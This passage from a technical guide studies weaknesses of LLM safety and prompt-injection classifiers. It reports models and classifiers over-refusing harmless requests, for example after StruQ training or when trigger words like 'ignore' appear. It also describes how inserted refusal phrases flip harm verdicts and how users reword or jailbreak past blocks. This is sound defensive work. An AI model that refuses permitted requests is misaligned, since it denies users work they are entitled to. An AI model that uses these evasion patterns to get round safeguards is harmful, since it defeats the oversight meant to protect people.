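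The number of phrases matters when comparing such results, since one phrase changed 10% of GuardReasoner 1B's verdicts and six phrases together changed 28%. Position made little difference on a second test set, where refusals changed between 55% and 59% of WildGuard's verdicts whether they came at the beginning, middle or end.

Feng and colleagues also shortened the phrases. Incomplete refusals had a smaller effect, and a fragment that didn't express a refusal had none, so WildGuard seems to respond to the refusal itself rather than to any stock wording. WildGuard also separately classifies whether an answer is a refusal. In 38% of the cases where a phrase changed the harm verdict, the refusal verdict stayed the same, so mistaking the whole answer for a refusal can't explain those cases.

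The likely cause is visible in the training data. These are the labels on answers to harmful requests:

| Answer | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | Harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | Harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal | Harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal | Harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

Developers often use safety-trained models to write the harmless answers and models without such training to write the harmful ones. The safety-trained models mostly refuse and the others mostly comply, so almost no answer both refuses and complies. Even if every label in the table is correct, the classifier could still learn to treat any answer containing a refusal as harmless.

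The comparison between training sets fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the classifiers also differ in base model, size, policy and training method. Size appears to matter, since refusals changed far more verdicts for the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 than for the larger one. The strength of the link between refusals and harmless labels in the training data also does not predict which classifiers do better. Labelling every refusal harmless and every other answer harmful would be right for 89% of the WildGuardMix answers and 93% of the GR-Train answers, yet the GuardReasoner classifiers did better than WildGuard. Their 114 counterexamples or the reasoning they write out before each verdict may have helped.

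Aegis 2.0 also differs in including 5,200 added synthetic harmless answers, some of which explain the danger or offer other help instead of simply refusing. These make the harmless class more varied but do not supply harmful answers that contain refusals. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once on WildGuardMix as it stands and once with harmful answers that contain refusals added. Feng and colleagues did not run this test.

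They edited the trained classifiers instead. They froze the weights and attached an on/off switch to each component, meaning each attention head and each neuron in the feed-forward layers. An optimisation procedure then divided the components into two groups. The first had to reproduce the classifier's normal output on ordinary answers, half of them genuine refusals. The second had to reproduce its mistakes on harmful answers with a refusal added, and a penalty kept this group small. They then switched off the second group, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components, depending on the classifier.

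Across seven classifiers (the two trained on Aegis 2.0 data had little to correct), the average share of changed verdicts fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. Before the edit, neutral sentences had changed an average of 4.2% of verdicts. The edit also helped with refusals in the middle and at the end of answers, and on a dataset not used to choose the components. But all these tests used the same three phrases as the optimisation, so they do not show how well the edit works against other refusals.

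The F1 scores, recall and class sizes imply that the edit also made all seven classifiers flag more harmless answers. Average F1 barely changed, from 75.3 to 75.0, while recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%. By the same calculation, the average false positive rate rose from about 3.7% to 5.8%, and the rate for Llama Guard 3 1B doubled from about 6% to 12%. A stricter classifier will change fewer verdicts to harmless even if it relies on refusals just as much. Lowering the original classifiers' thresholds until their false positive rates matched the new ones would show how much of the improvement came from strictness alone.

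### Harmless requests with alarming words

In WildGuard's training data, harmless requests tend to be questions and harmful ones instructions. *Shortcut Learning in Safety* (Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2025) found that the question mark and the words "I", "What", "How" and "can" were most strongly associated with the harmless label. The paper listed the 100 words most associated with each label for WildGuard and for NemoGuard, another open classifier, and tested whether the classifiers depended on them.

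One test used random strings of words from the harmful list. Both classifiers generally flagged more of these strings as the strings got longer, which did not happen with strings of random vocabulary. This is weak evidence of over-blocking, since nobody sends such strings and a cautious classifier might reasonably flag so many alarming words together.

The other test uses inputs that are more like real requests. Tasawong and colleagues added words from the harmless list to 683 harmful requests. NemoGuard then missed as many as 135 of them, and WildGuard as many as 20. Their recall on the same benchmark implies that NemoGuard had missed about 40 before the words were added and WildGuard about five, so the miss rate rose from about 6% to up to 20% for NemoGuard, but only from about 1% to up to 3% for WildGuard.

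WildGuard's results on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless requests with similar-looking harmful ones, also suggest that it depends only partly on question words. Words from the harmless list make up 36% of the harmful requests in XSTest, slightly more than in WildGuard's harmless training examples, yet WildGuard caught 91.5% of those harmful requests.

Prompt-injection classifiers have had more trouble with single words. To measure this, Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless prompts. They selected words that ranked much higher by frequency in attacks than in harmless text. A language model and three security specialists then removed irrelevant words, leaving 113, including "ignore". GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of these words, and people checked the results.

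The first version of Prompt Guard flagged 99.1% of NotInject prompts, but it also flagged 73% of ordinary harmless prompts, so trigger words explain only part of its failure. ProtectAI v2 flagged 43.4% of NotInject prompts and 14% of the ordinary ones, which is better evidence of reliance on particular words. Llama Guard 3 flagged one NotInject prompt, but it caught only 28% of the attacks, as expected of a classifier trained on harmful content rather than injections.

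Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, repeated the test on the 113 prompts with three trigger words each, then deleted those words and tested the same prompts again. The table shows the share of harmless prompts flagged:

| Classifier | Ordinary prompts | NotInject, three trigger words | Same prompts without them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
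| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li, Yu and colleagues say that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50%. They get that figure by comparing the first two columns, which cover different prompts, and the NotInject prompts have three trigger words rather than one. The last two columns isolate the effect of the words much better. For Lakera Guard, a commercial service, deleting the trigger words lowered the rate by 11 points, less than a quarter of the 49-point gap between the first two columns. Something else about the prompts, perhaps GPT-4o-mini's style, must account for the rest. For ProtectAI v2, the words account for 30 of the 40 points.

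Deleting three words can also leave an odd sentence, so the comparison should include prompts with three neutral words deleted. The paper states that inserting neutral words did not have the same effect as inserting trigger words, but it gives no rates.

Results for a commercial service can also go out of date. In 2024, Lakera Guard flagged about 42 of the 339 NotInject prompts. In the later test, it flagged 66 of the 113 prompts with three trigger words alone, so the service or its settings must have changed.

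Training a chat model itself to resist injections can produce similar errors. Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, tested Llama 3 on 61 harmless technical texts containing phrases such as "override timeout settings". The original model refused none of them, while a version trained with a defence called StruQ refused 70.5%. Despite the extra refusals, the share of attacks refused fell from 82.7% to 37.4% after the training. Li, Yu and colleagues gave a StruQ-trained Llama 3 two harmless questions from a general-knowledge test. It failed to answer the first 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time. Attacks in the training data usually come after a legitimate instruction, so the model may have learned to rely on position too.

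### Identity terms and dialect

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018), Dixon and colleagues found similar errors in a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The classifier gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing words such as "gay", which appeared disproportionately often in the toxic training comments. The researchers measured this bias with template sentences that differed only in the identity term, an early form of controlled edit, and reduced it by adding harmless text containing those terms to the training data.

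Sap and colleagues identified a different cause in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). Annotators were more likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, and classifiers trained on those labels repeated the pattern. Adding harmless examples helps when the sample is skewed but correctly labeled. It won't help if annotators mislabel the new examples too, so someone familiar with the dialect needs to review the labels.

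Current classifiers show comparable differences, though the evidence is less controlled. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran three classifiers on sentences from web pages:

| Classifier | Sentences mentioning cisgender people, flagged | Sentences mentioning transgender people, flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
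| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These differences do not show that the identity terms caused the flags. The sample contained only sentences that at least one of four older filters had already flagged, and one filter was a list of sexual words. That list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of the others, so the classifiers may have responded to the sexual vocabulary. This could also explain why Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, since 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans contained a word from the list.

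Swapping the identity term in otherwise identical sentences would separate the two explanations. A developer could compare the classifier's output for "I'm a transgender man looking for a dentist" and "I'm a cisgender man looking for a dentist", and change "dentist" to another profession as the neutral edit. Dialect is harder to test because rewriting a request changes many words at once. Speakers of the target dialect should write the new version, and a paraphrase within the original dialect can serve as the neutral edit.

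Swaps do not work for slurs that members of a group use among themselves, because changing the speaker or the context can change whether the text is harmful. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) therefore compared classifiers with the judgements of at least five members of the community concerned on each of 300 posts containing one of three slurs. No system agreed reliably with the community members, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The results for Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard are harder to interpret, because the paper counted every flagged post as a judgement that the slur was derogatory, and some posts may have been flagged for breaking another rule.

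Chat models can also respond differently to a stated identity than to a dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), stating that the user was Black raised refusal rates, and users got better results by writing in a dialect than by naming their group. A developer who tests only identity terms may therefore miss errors that depend on dialect, and vice versa.

### Counting label combinations before training

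Developers can find many likely shortcuts before they train anything by counting how often each feature occurs with each label. The result is a contingency table like the one for refusals above. If a feature and a label were unrelated, the expected number of examples with both would be

expected count = examples with the feature × examples with the label / all examples

For harmful refusals in WildGuardMix, this gives an expected count of 10,651 × 8,341 / 21,286, or about 4,170, and the actual count is zero. In GR-Train the expected count is about 9,450 and the actual count is 114. Real refusals are usually harmless, so the developer does not need to reach the expected count, but only to include enough harmful refusals for the classifier to learn that a refusal can be harmful.

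For single words, a program can make the tables automatically. Tasawong and colleagues rank words by local mutual information (LMI):

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log(p(y | w) / p(y))

Here p(w, y) measures how often the word and label occur together, and the logarithm measures how much the word raises the probability of the label. Suppose half of 10,000 requests are harmful. "Ignore" appears in 400 harmful requests and 20 harmless ones, and "sudo", a command that runs a program with administrator rights, appears in 30 harmful requests and no harmless ones. With natural logarithms, the LMI for the harmful label is 0.026 for "ignore" and 0.002 for "sudo". "Ignore" ranks first because it appears in more requests, even though every request containing "sudo" is harmful.

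The developer should list reasonably common words that appear under only one label. A word that is unrelated to the label and appears in five requests from a balanced collection has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing under only one label. Among 8,000 such words, about 500 will look like perfect predictors. For a word that appears in 20 requests, the chance falls to about 1 in 500,000.

The full check could go as follows:

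1. List the features to count, including common words, identity terms, refusals, question marks and formatting. Refusals need their own labels because their wording varies.
2. Count each feature by label, separately for requests and answers. For answers, count those to harmful requests separately, because answers to harmless requests can hide a missing combination.
3. Repeat the count within each source, since a feature may stand in for the dataset.
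4. Read examples of the most uneven combinations and decide whether the feature really affects harmfulness.
5. Add examples of the rare combinations, then test the trained classifier with controlled edits.

The last step is necessary because a classifier might not use a feature even if it is more common in one class of the training data than the other. Question words were strongly associated with harmless requests in WildGuard's training data, yet adding them changed few of the classifier's verdicts.

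### Choosing a remedy

Hard negatives are the usual remedy for over-blocking. Li and Liu generated them for the words that their own classifier had misjudged. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and none is an injection by itself, so any token it flagged was suspect. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless sentences containing one to three of the suspect tokens, and they trained the classifier again from scratch:

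| Training data and method | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---:|---:|
| Basic collection | 24.8% | 70.2% |
| With 435 extra examples, mainly attacks in unusual formats | 35.7% | 76.0% |
| The same, with a standard correction for shortcuts | 13.3% | 65.5% |
| The same, with 1,000 hard negatives instead of the correction | 12.7% | 77.4% |

Adding attacks without similar harmless examples increased false alarms by 11 points. The standard correction removed those false alarms but made the classifier miss many more attacks. Adding hard negatives reduced false alarms without lowering recall. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the hard negatives worked much less well than retraining from scratch, and the resulting classifier still flagged 31.9% of NotInject.

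The benefit on real requests may be smaller. The same model wrote both NotInject and the hard negatives, following the same instructions and using one to three listed words per sentence. The classifier may have learned to recognise sentences written this way as harmless. A fairer test would use real requests that contain the listed words, such as a programmer's question about ignoring a compiler warning.

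Fixing the refusal shortcut requires harmful examples that contain refusals, so hard negatives, which are harmless, cannot fix it. The developer could add refusals to some harmful answers, varying the wording and position, and keep those answers labeled harmful. The harmless class would also need answers that decline and then continue at length, for example with safety advice. Otherwise the classifier could learn to label any refusal followed by more text as harmful. Dixon and colleagues' experiment supports the general approach of adding a missing combination, but it used harmless comments with identity terms rather than harmful answers with refusals.

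A related approach is to train on pairs that share vocabulary but differ in intent, as Astroware did for HaloGuard. *The Illusion of Intent* tested linear probes that detect malicious prompts. The probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 on test prompts without their usual vocabulary cues. Removing useful words alone should have lowered the AUC only to about 0.5, so the edit probably also left or introduced cues that made the probes score benign prompts as more malicious than malicious ones. In a pilot study, paired training improved results on pairs that shared vocabulary but differed in intent.

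An operator who cannot retrain a classifier can correct its scores instead. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each request, which destroys most of its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and scored it again. They then subtracted part of the second score from the first, depending on how many listed words the request contained. At full strength, the correction for harmful-associated words raised WildGuard's average precision over six benchmarks from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for harmless-associated words lowered precision and raised recall. Because words carry some evidence about harm, subtraction removes that evidence along with the error. The method also requires scoring every request twice.

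The component edit by Feng and colleagues adds no computation when the classifier runs, but it needs access to the weights and examples of the mistake. It suits an operator who has downloaded a classifier and found a specific fault. A developer who controls the training data can add the missing examples and retrain, which also lets the classifier learn when the word or phrase does matter. In either case, the operator or developer should reset the threshold on ordinary requests before comparing the old and new classifiers, so that a change in strictness is not mistaken for less reliance on particular words.

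## Accounting for users who reword refused requests

Testing a classifier on a fixed set of texts doesn't show what users do after a refusal. Some leave, some resend the request, and some reword it. The later requests in a log therefore depend partly on the classifier's earlier verdicts, so a different classifier would have produced a different log.

### How a refusal changes the data

People whose harmless requests a classifier wrongly blocked also leave, resend and reword. Each reaction affects the data differently:

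| After the refusal, the user | Effect if the request was harmful | Effect if the request was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | The log has one attempt and no later ones | The log lacks the ordinary follow-up questions on that subject |
| Resends | Copies give one person's wording extra weight | The log contains many copies of one false alarm |
| Rewords | The variants drift towards wording that this classifier passes | The log gains a blocked and an accepted version of the same harmless question |

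Trying again is weak evidence of harmful intent. In the earlier example of a service with one million requests, the classifier flagged 4,500 harmful requests and 9,950 harmless ones. Suppose 60% of the users with harmful requests try again, and 30% of the others do. That gives 2,700 harmful retries and 2,985 harmless ones. A developer who labelled every retry as harmful would mislabel 53% of them.

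### What users do after a refusal

Chat models sometimes refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this variation to measure how refusals affect whether users send another message in the same conversation. The data came from two public collections of chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. He compared conversations that opened with nearly identical requests, where the same model had refused one request and answered the other. He also used a statistical model to adjust for the content and moderation score of every request.

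The study covered 15 models in 19 combinations of model and log sample, 13 of which gave precise estimates. In seven of the 13, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and in the other six the effect was indistinguishable from zero. For some models, the adjustment changed the estimate greatly. Users of Koala-13b continued 21 points less often after a refusal than after an answer, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points. Most of the raw gap arose because people who send risky requests tend to stop early anyway.

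For GPT-3.5-turbo, refusals appeared to increase continuation by 8.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5.9 to 22.2. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to 1.9 points. He attributes the higher figure to users who kept retrying.

A language model also classified 3,046 messages that users sent after refusals. Of those that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the request and another 20% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 6.5% after an answer. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, 41% of the messages after a refusal were blank. Data cleaning usually deletes blank rows, which would remove the evidence that these users persisted.

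*RAW* counts a user who starts again in a new conversation as having left. Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) found in *The Garden of Forking Prompts* that this mistake could be common. They searched 275,635 story requests in WildChat for edited versions of the same prompt. When they found an earlier version of a request, it was in a different conversation 94.2% of the time. The share would probably be lower for follow-ups in general, because the study covered edited versions of whole prompts but not short instructions to change a story. Even so, *RAW* probably overstates how many users gave up.

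Deshmukh and colleagues also counted resends, meaning the same text sent again within two hours, which excludes rewordings. They found that 17% of sensitive story prompts that followed a refusal were resends, compared with 8% of those that followed an answer. The comparison is within users, so the difference is not just due to persistent people receiving more refusals. Users may resend an answered prompt to get another version of the story, which would explain the 8%.

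Much rewording is unrelated to refusals. Users who wrote both explicit and other stories produced 1.78 times as many versions of the explicit ones as of the others. Among stories with no refusals, the ratio was still 1.54.

It is less clear how often a refusal leads someone to try a jailbreak. In 83.1% of the linked sequences with a jailbreak, the first one was in the opening prompt, so Deshmukh and colleagues suggest that most of these users start with one. However, they linked prompts by comparing their first 300 tokens, so if a user resubmitted a refused request with a long jailbreak in front, the method could treat it as a new sequence. In *RAW*, jailbreak tactics were more common after refusals, which suggests that some users do respond to a refusal by trying a jailbreak.

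Both studies measured refusals by chat models in English, mostly on free research services, not blocks by a separate classifier. Kireyev's method works only if the same text can get different verdicts, but many classifiers give a text the same score every time. An operator could instead compare users whose first requests scored just above and just below the threshold. The two groups should be similar apart from the verdict, unless some users had already adjusted their wording to pass.

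### Choosing the cheapest wording that passes

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the problem as a game. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives 1 for accepted inputs and −1 for rejected ones. A user with original input x then submits the version y that gives the best result after subtracting the cost of the change:

Δ(x) = argmax over y of [f(y) − c(x, y)]

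A user gains 2 when a rejected input becomes accepted, so they change it only if some accepted version costs less than 2. The designer wants the classifier to give Δ(x), the version the user submits, the correct label of the original input x.

For example, suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 10 and blocks those scoring 6 or more. Lowering the score by one point costs the user 1, so nobody will lower it by 2 points or more. The original requests have these scores:

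| Score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 2 |
| 6 to below 8 | 30 | 8 |
| 4 to below 6 | 15 | 40 |
| Below 4 | 5 | 950 |

If nobody rewords, the classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful requests. If everyone rewords when it is worthwhile, the 30 harmful requests between 6 and 8 move just below 6, and recall falls to 50%. The designer can anticipate this by lowering the threshold to 4:

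| Threshold | Who rewords | Recall | False positive rate |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 6 | Nobody | 80% | 1.0% |
| 6 | Everyone who gains by it | 50% | 0.2% |
| 4 | Everyone who gains by it | 80% | 1.0% |
| 4 | Only users with harmful requests | 80% | 5.0% |

The lower threshold restores recall, but 40 harmless users who used to get an answer on the first try now have to reword their request or go without one. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) studies groups that differ in how difficult it is for them to change their input. In a chat service, someone writing in a second language may find it hard to rephrase a harmless question, while a practised jailbreaker may have other wording ready. The last row of the table shows the extreme case.

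Hardt and colleagues prove that a designer can find a nearly optimal classifier efficiently when costs are "separable", which means that they have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}

In a simple case, a spammer loses revenue by removing a link from a message. The cost is the difference between the message's usefulness before and after the change. For general cost functions, finding a nearly optimal classifier is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

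They tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers changed their reviews only slightly and the assumed costs were wrong. However, they simulated the spammers' responses and described their cost values as rather arbitrary, so the experiment does not show how real spammers would respond.

### Retraining on data that the classifier has changed

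If the developer in the example retrains after everyone has reworded, with the threshold at 6, the log contains 30 harmful and 8 harmless requests just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold slightly would catch them, but users would then reword again to score lower. If requests are evenly spread within each band and both kinds of error count equally, retraining stops lowering the threshold at about 5.1. About 23 harmful and 23 harmless reworded requests are then just below it, so catching them would bring no benefit.

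The classifier now makes about 42 errors (36 missed harmful requests and 6 false alarms). A threshold of 4 would produce only 30, but retraining does not reach it because the log records only how users responded to the old threshold, which was much higher.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of such feedback. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Its performative risk is the average loss on the data that it produces:

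PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if it minimises this risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. The threshold of 5.1 is stable, but the threshold of 4 is better, so a stable model is not always optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

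Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable point under three conditions. The loss must be smooth and strongly convex (roughly, a single smooth bowl), and a small change in the model must cause only a small change in the data. They measure the size of the response with a number ε:

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε × ‖θ − θ′‖

The left side is the distance between the two data distributions, and the right side is ε times the distance between the models. Their proof of convergence requires ε to be small enough. Under somewhat different conditions on the loss, they also prove that stable and optimal models are close together. That result does not apply to the threshold example, because the number of errors is not a convex loss.

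They also assume that a model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, instead let the new data depend on the previous data as well as the current model. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the population adapts in each round. If 30% of the users who have not yet adapted to a new classifier do so each week, 76% will have adapted after four weeks. Training data from the first week would mostly reflect the old classifier.

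This memory can prevent retraining from settling. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, each round multiplies the difference between successive models by 2ε. If the data depended only on the current model, the factor would be ε. With ε = 0.6, the differences would shrink by 40% per round without memory but grow by 20% with it. Brown and colleagues also analyse a procedure that retrains the classifier only once the data have nearly settled. It needs fewer rounds of retraining in some cases, but an operator would have to leave a known weakness in place for longer.

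### Whether these models fit language

Users of a chat service usually see only a refusal, not the classifier's rules or score, and may not know whether a classifier or the main model refused them. But anyone can inspect an open classifier, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn about a secret one from its verdicts. The assumption that users know the classifier is therefore reasonable for some persistent users, but not for someone whose harmless question is refused once.

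The cost of rewording is harder to model. *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to social media posts. It represents each post as a point in a continuous space and makes the cost of a change proportional to the squared distance it moves the point. This fits text poorly, because changing one word can reverse the meaning, while pasting in a long passage takes almost no effort. Separable costs may be more realistic, since vaguer wording can make the answer less useful to the user, just as removing a link makes spam less profitable.

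Rewording a request can also change its correct label, whereas in Hardt and colleagues' model the label depends only on the original input. For example, a user might ask how to forge a prescription and, after a refusal, ask how to replace a lost one. The first request is harmful and the second is harmless, so labeling both as harmful would teach the classifier to block a legitimate question.

The main model may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so each request has a probability of being refused. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the theory to classifiers with random verdicts. Users in the paper's model choose only once, whereas chat users can try repeatedly.

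The assumption of gradual change may also fail. If a small update blocks a template that thousands of people share, they could all switch to another within days. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by letting the data depend on a model's predictions rather than its parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) makes no assumption about how the data depend on earlier models.

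These theories explain why recall can fall after deployment and why retraining may not restore it. They cannot predict the size of the effect for a particular chat service without data on how its users respond. Hardt and colleagues, Perdomo and colleagues, and Ahmadi and colleagues all tested their methods on simulated responses.

### How a few users can dominate a dataset

Suppose 950 users each send one request and 50 users each send 20 variants of a request. The 50 persistent users are 5% of all users but supply 1,000 of the dataset's 1,950 requests, or 51%.

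If the developer puts a random 80% of the requests in the training set, the chance that all 20 of one user's variants end up there is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, so nearly all the persistent users will have variants in both the training and test data. Suppose all the requests are harmful, and the classifier catches 70% of those from new users but 95% of those with a variant in its training data. The random split gives a measured recall of about 83%, while a split by user gives 70%.

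Repeated requests also make results less certain than the number of examples suggests. If m_u is the number of requests from user u, and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on requests from the same user, the effective sample size is approximately

n / (1 + (m̄ − 1)ρ), where m̄ = Σ m_u² / Σ m_u

Here m̄ is 20,950 / 1,950, or 10.7. If all of a user's variants receive the same verdict (ρ = 1), the 1,950 requests are equivalent to about 180 independent ones, and with ρ = 0.5 to about 330. Taking one random request from each user gives 1,000 independent examples but discards almost half the data.

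Real logs can be similarly uneven. One of Kireyev's samples had 20,690 conversations from 1,017 internet addresses, while another had 14,966 conversations from 10,399 addresses. In the GPT-3.5-turbo sample, accounting for repeated users made the standard error 6.55 times as large. For that estimate, 29,936 conversations gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones would have.

Sampling by user changes what an estimate measures. If all 50 persistent users and 10 of the others sent only harmful requests, 52% of the requests would be harmful, but 6% of the users would have sent them. An operator planning how many reviewers to hire needs the share of requests, while a developer who wants to know how many people seek harmful content needs the share of users.

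### Linking attempts and splitting the data

To keep related attempts together, a developer first has to find them. Splitting by conversation is not enough, since most of the linked story prompts came from different conversations. A practical procedure is:

1. Replace each account name with a pseudonym, and group its requests across conversations.
2. Within each account, link each request to the most similar earlier one from a set period, such as a week.
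3. Link accounts that send nearly identical, distinctive texts.
4. Put each resulting group entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.
5. Draw one request per group, or give each request in a group of m a weight of 1/m.

Weighting is usually better for training because it keeps the different wordings without letting one person dominate. Drawing a single request is simpler for testing.

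Deshmukh and colleagues linked two prompts if the sets of overlapping three-token runs in their openings had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. Two annotators checked 50 linked pairs and 50 unlinked ones and agreed with the method every time. The true error rate among linked pairs could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence. The unlinked pairs were random, so most were probably easy to tell apart, and the check gives little evidence of how many heavily reworded requests the method missed. Searching by meaning could find some of these.

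The same study merged internet addresses whose prompts fell into the same group and treated each merged set as one "inferred user". One inferred user accounted for 5,560 of the 24,291 editing sequences, or 23%. This could be a single person on several networks, or many people sharing a template. Merging addresses is safe when splitting data, because it only keeps similar texts together, but it is riskier when counting users, because it can count many people as one. If a popular template joins a large part of the collection into one group, the developer can put that group in the training data and test on the rest.

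### Labelling whole sequences

Reviewers should see all linked attempts and the verdict on each. For example, a programmer might ask "How do I kill a child process?", receive a refusal, and then ask "How do I stop a subprocess in Python?" The second request clarifies the first. Reviewers can then label both as harmless, and the first becomes a useful hard negative.

Each request still needs its own label, because users can switch between harmful and harmless requests. Some requests need two labels, one for the text alone and one for the text in context. A classifier that reads only the latest message should train on the text-only label. The in-context label can depend on earlier messages that the classifier doesn't see, so identical texts could have opposite labels. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can use the in-context label.

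Reviewers also need to see attempts that the classifier passed. Otherwise selective labelling will leave out the last wording in many sequences, which may be the one that got through.

Each record should also contain the request's position in its sequence of attempts, the previous verdict, and the version and threshold of the classifier that gave it. The developer can use these fields to report recall separately for first attempts and later ones. First attempts depend less on earlier verdicts, although experienced users may already have adapted to the classifier. Later attempts in an old log show how users reworded requests in response to the old classifier, so they only roughly indicate how well a new one would perform.

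Recall per request can also overstate how well a classifier stops persistent users. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and its errors are independent, it will block every attempt in only 59% of five-attempt sequences. Variants from the same user are usually similar, so the errors will not be fully independent and the actual share may be higher. A developer can directly measure the share of harmful sequences in which the classifier blocked every harmful attempt. This measurement will matter more as jailbreak wording changes over the following months.

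### The privacy cost of linking

Linked requests reveal more about a person than separate ones. A single question about medication may be anonymous, but a month of linked questions could reveal an illness, a workplace and a family conflict. The people affected include users whom the classifier wrongly blocked. Some may have used a new account or network because they did not want anyone to connect their requests.

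WildChat's users agreed to the collection and publication of their chats for research, but Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge that linking different internet addresses goes further. They did not try to identify anyone, paraphrased their examples, and used a version of the data from which some users had been removed at their own request. Like hashes of short requests, hashes of internet addresses are easy to reverse by guessing, because IPv4, the older but still common system, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. Hashing with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

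A developer can reduce the risk by linking requests inside the logging system, exporting only random group numbers, and, after splitting the data, deleting the key and the table that connects groups to accounts. Deleting them makes it harder to add later attempts to the same group or to find all of one person's data if they ask for its deletion. Shortening the linking period also protects users, but it fails to connect the earlier and later requests of people who return after a long break.

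Linking requests by text alone avoids using account data. It can keep resends and light edits on the same side of the split between training and test data, which removes much of the leakage between the two. It cannot connect attempts that share little wording or meaning, or show how many people sent them. These limits may be acceptable for a public dataset, where the developer cannot control later use. A company measuring repeated attempts on its own service has a stronger case for linking by account, with a short retention period and access limited to the few people who need it.

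## Retraining as jailbreak wording changes

Jailbreak wording changes over months as well as within one user's retries. People post new templates, others copy them, and developers train their models to resist the popular ones. A classifier trained once will therefore receive more and more wording that was not in its training data. Its developer needs to know how quickly it gets worse and whether retraining helps.

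### Splitting the data by time

A split by time uses earlier examples for training and tests the classifier on each later period:

1. Sort the examples by the date on which users sent them, not the date on which someone collected or labelled them.
2. Choose a cut-off date. Train the classifier and set its threshold using only examples from before that date.
3. Run the classifier on each later month, and report recall and the false positive rate for each month separately.
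4. Move the cut-off forward and repeat, in case one unusual month determined the result.

With a random split, the classifier could be trained on templates from October and tested on requests from June, but a deployed classifier can't learn from future requests. Popular templates recur for months, so test data collected after a cut-off date will still contain older wording. Keeping those older templates in the test data gives a realistic estimate of overall recall, but the developer should also report recall on templates that first appeared after the cut-off.

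Recall on those templates depends on how much they differ from the jailbreaks in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) held out one type of jailbreak at a time and found that the classifier was less likely to detect types with more distinct strategies.

### Nine months without retraining

For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Huang and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month and tested it on the rest. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks the model missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

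They also retrained the classifier every week, in one version with human labels for all the new requests and in another with labels from the previous week's classifier. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed:

| Classifier | All later months, 1% false positives | All later months, 0.1% false positives | Last month, 0.1% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trained once | 2.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
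| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | – |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

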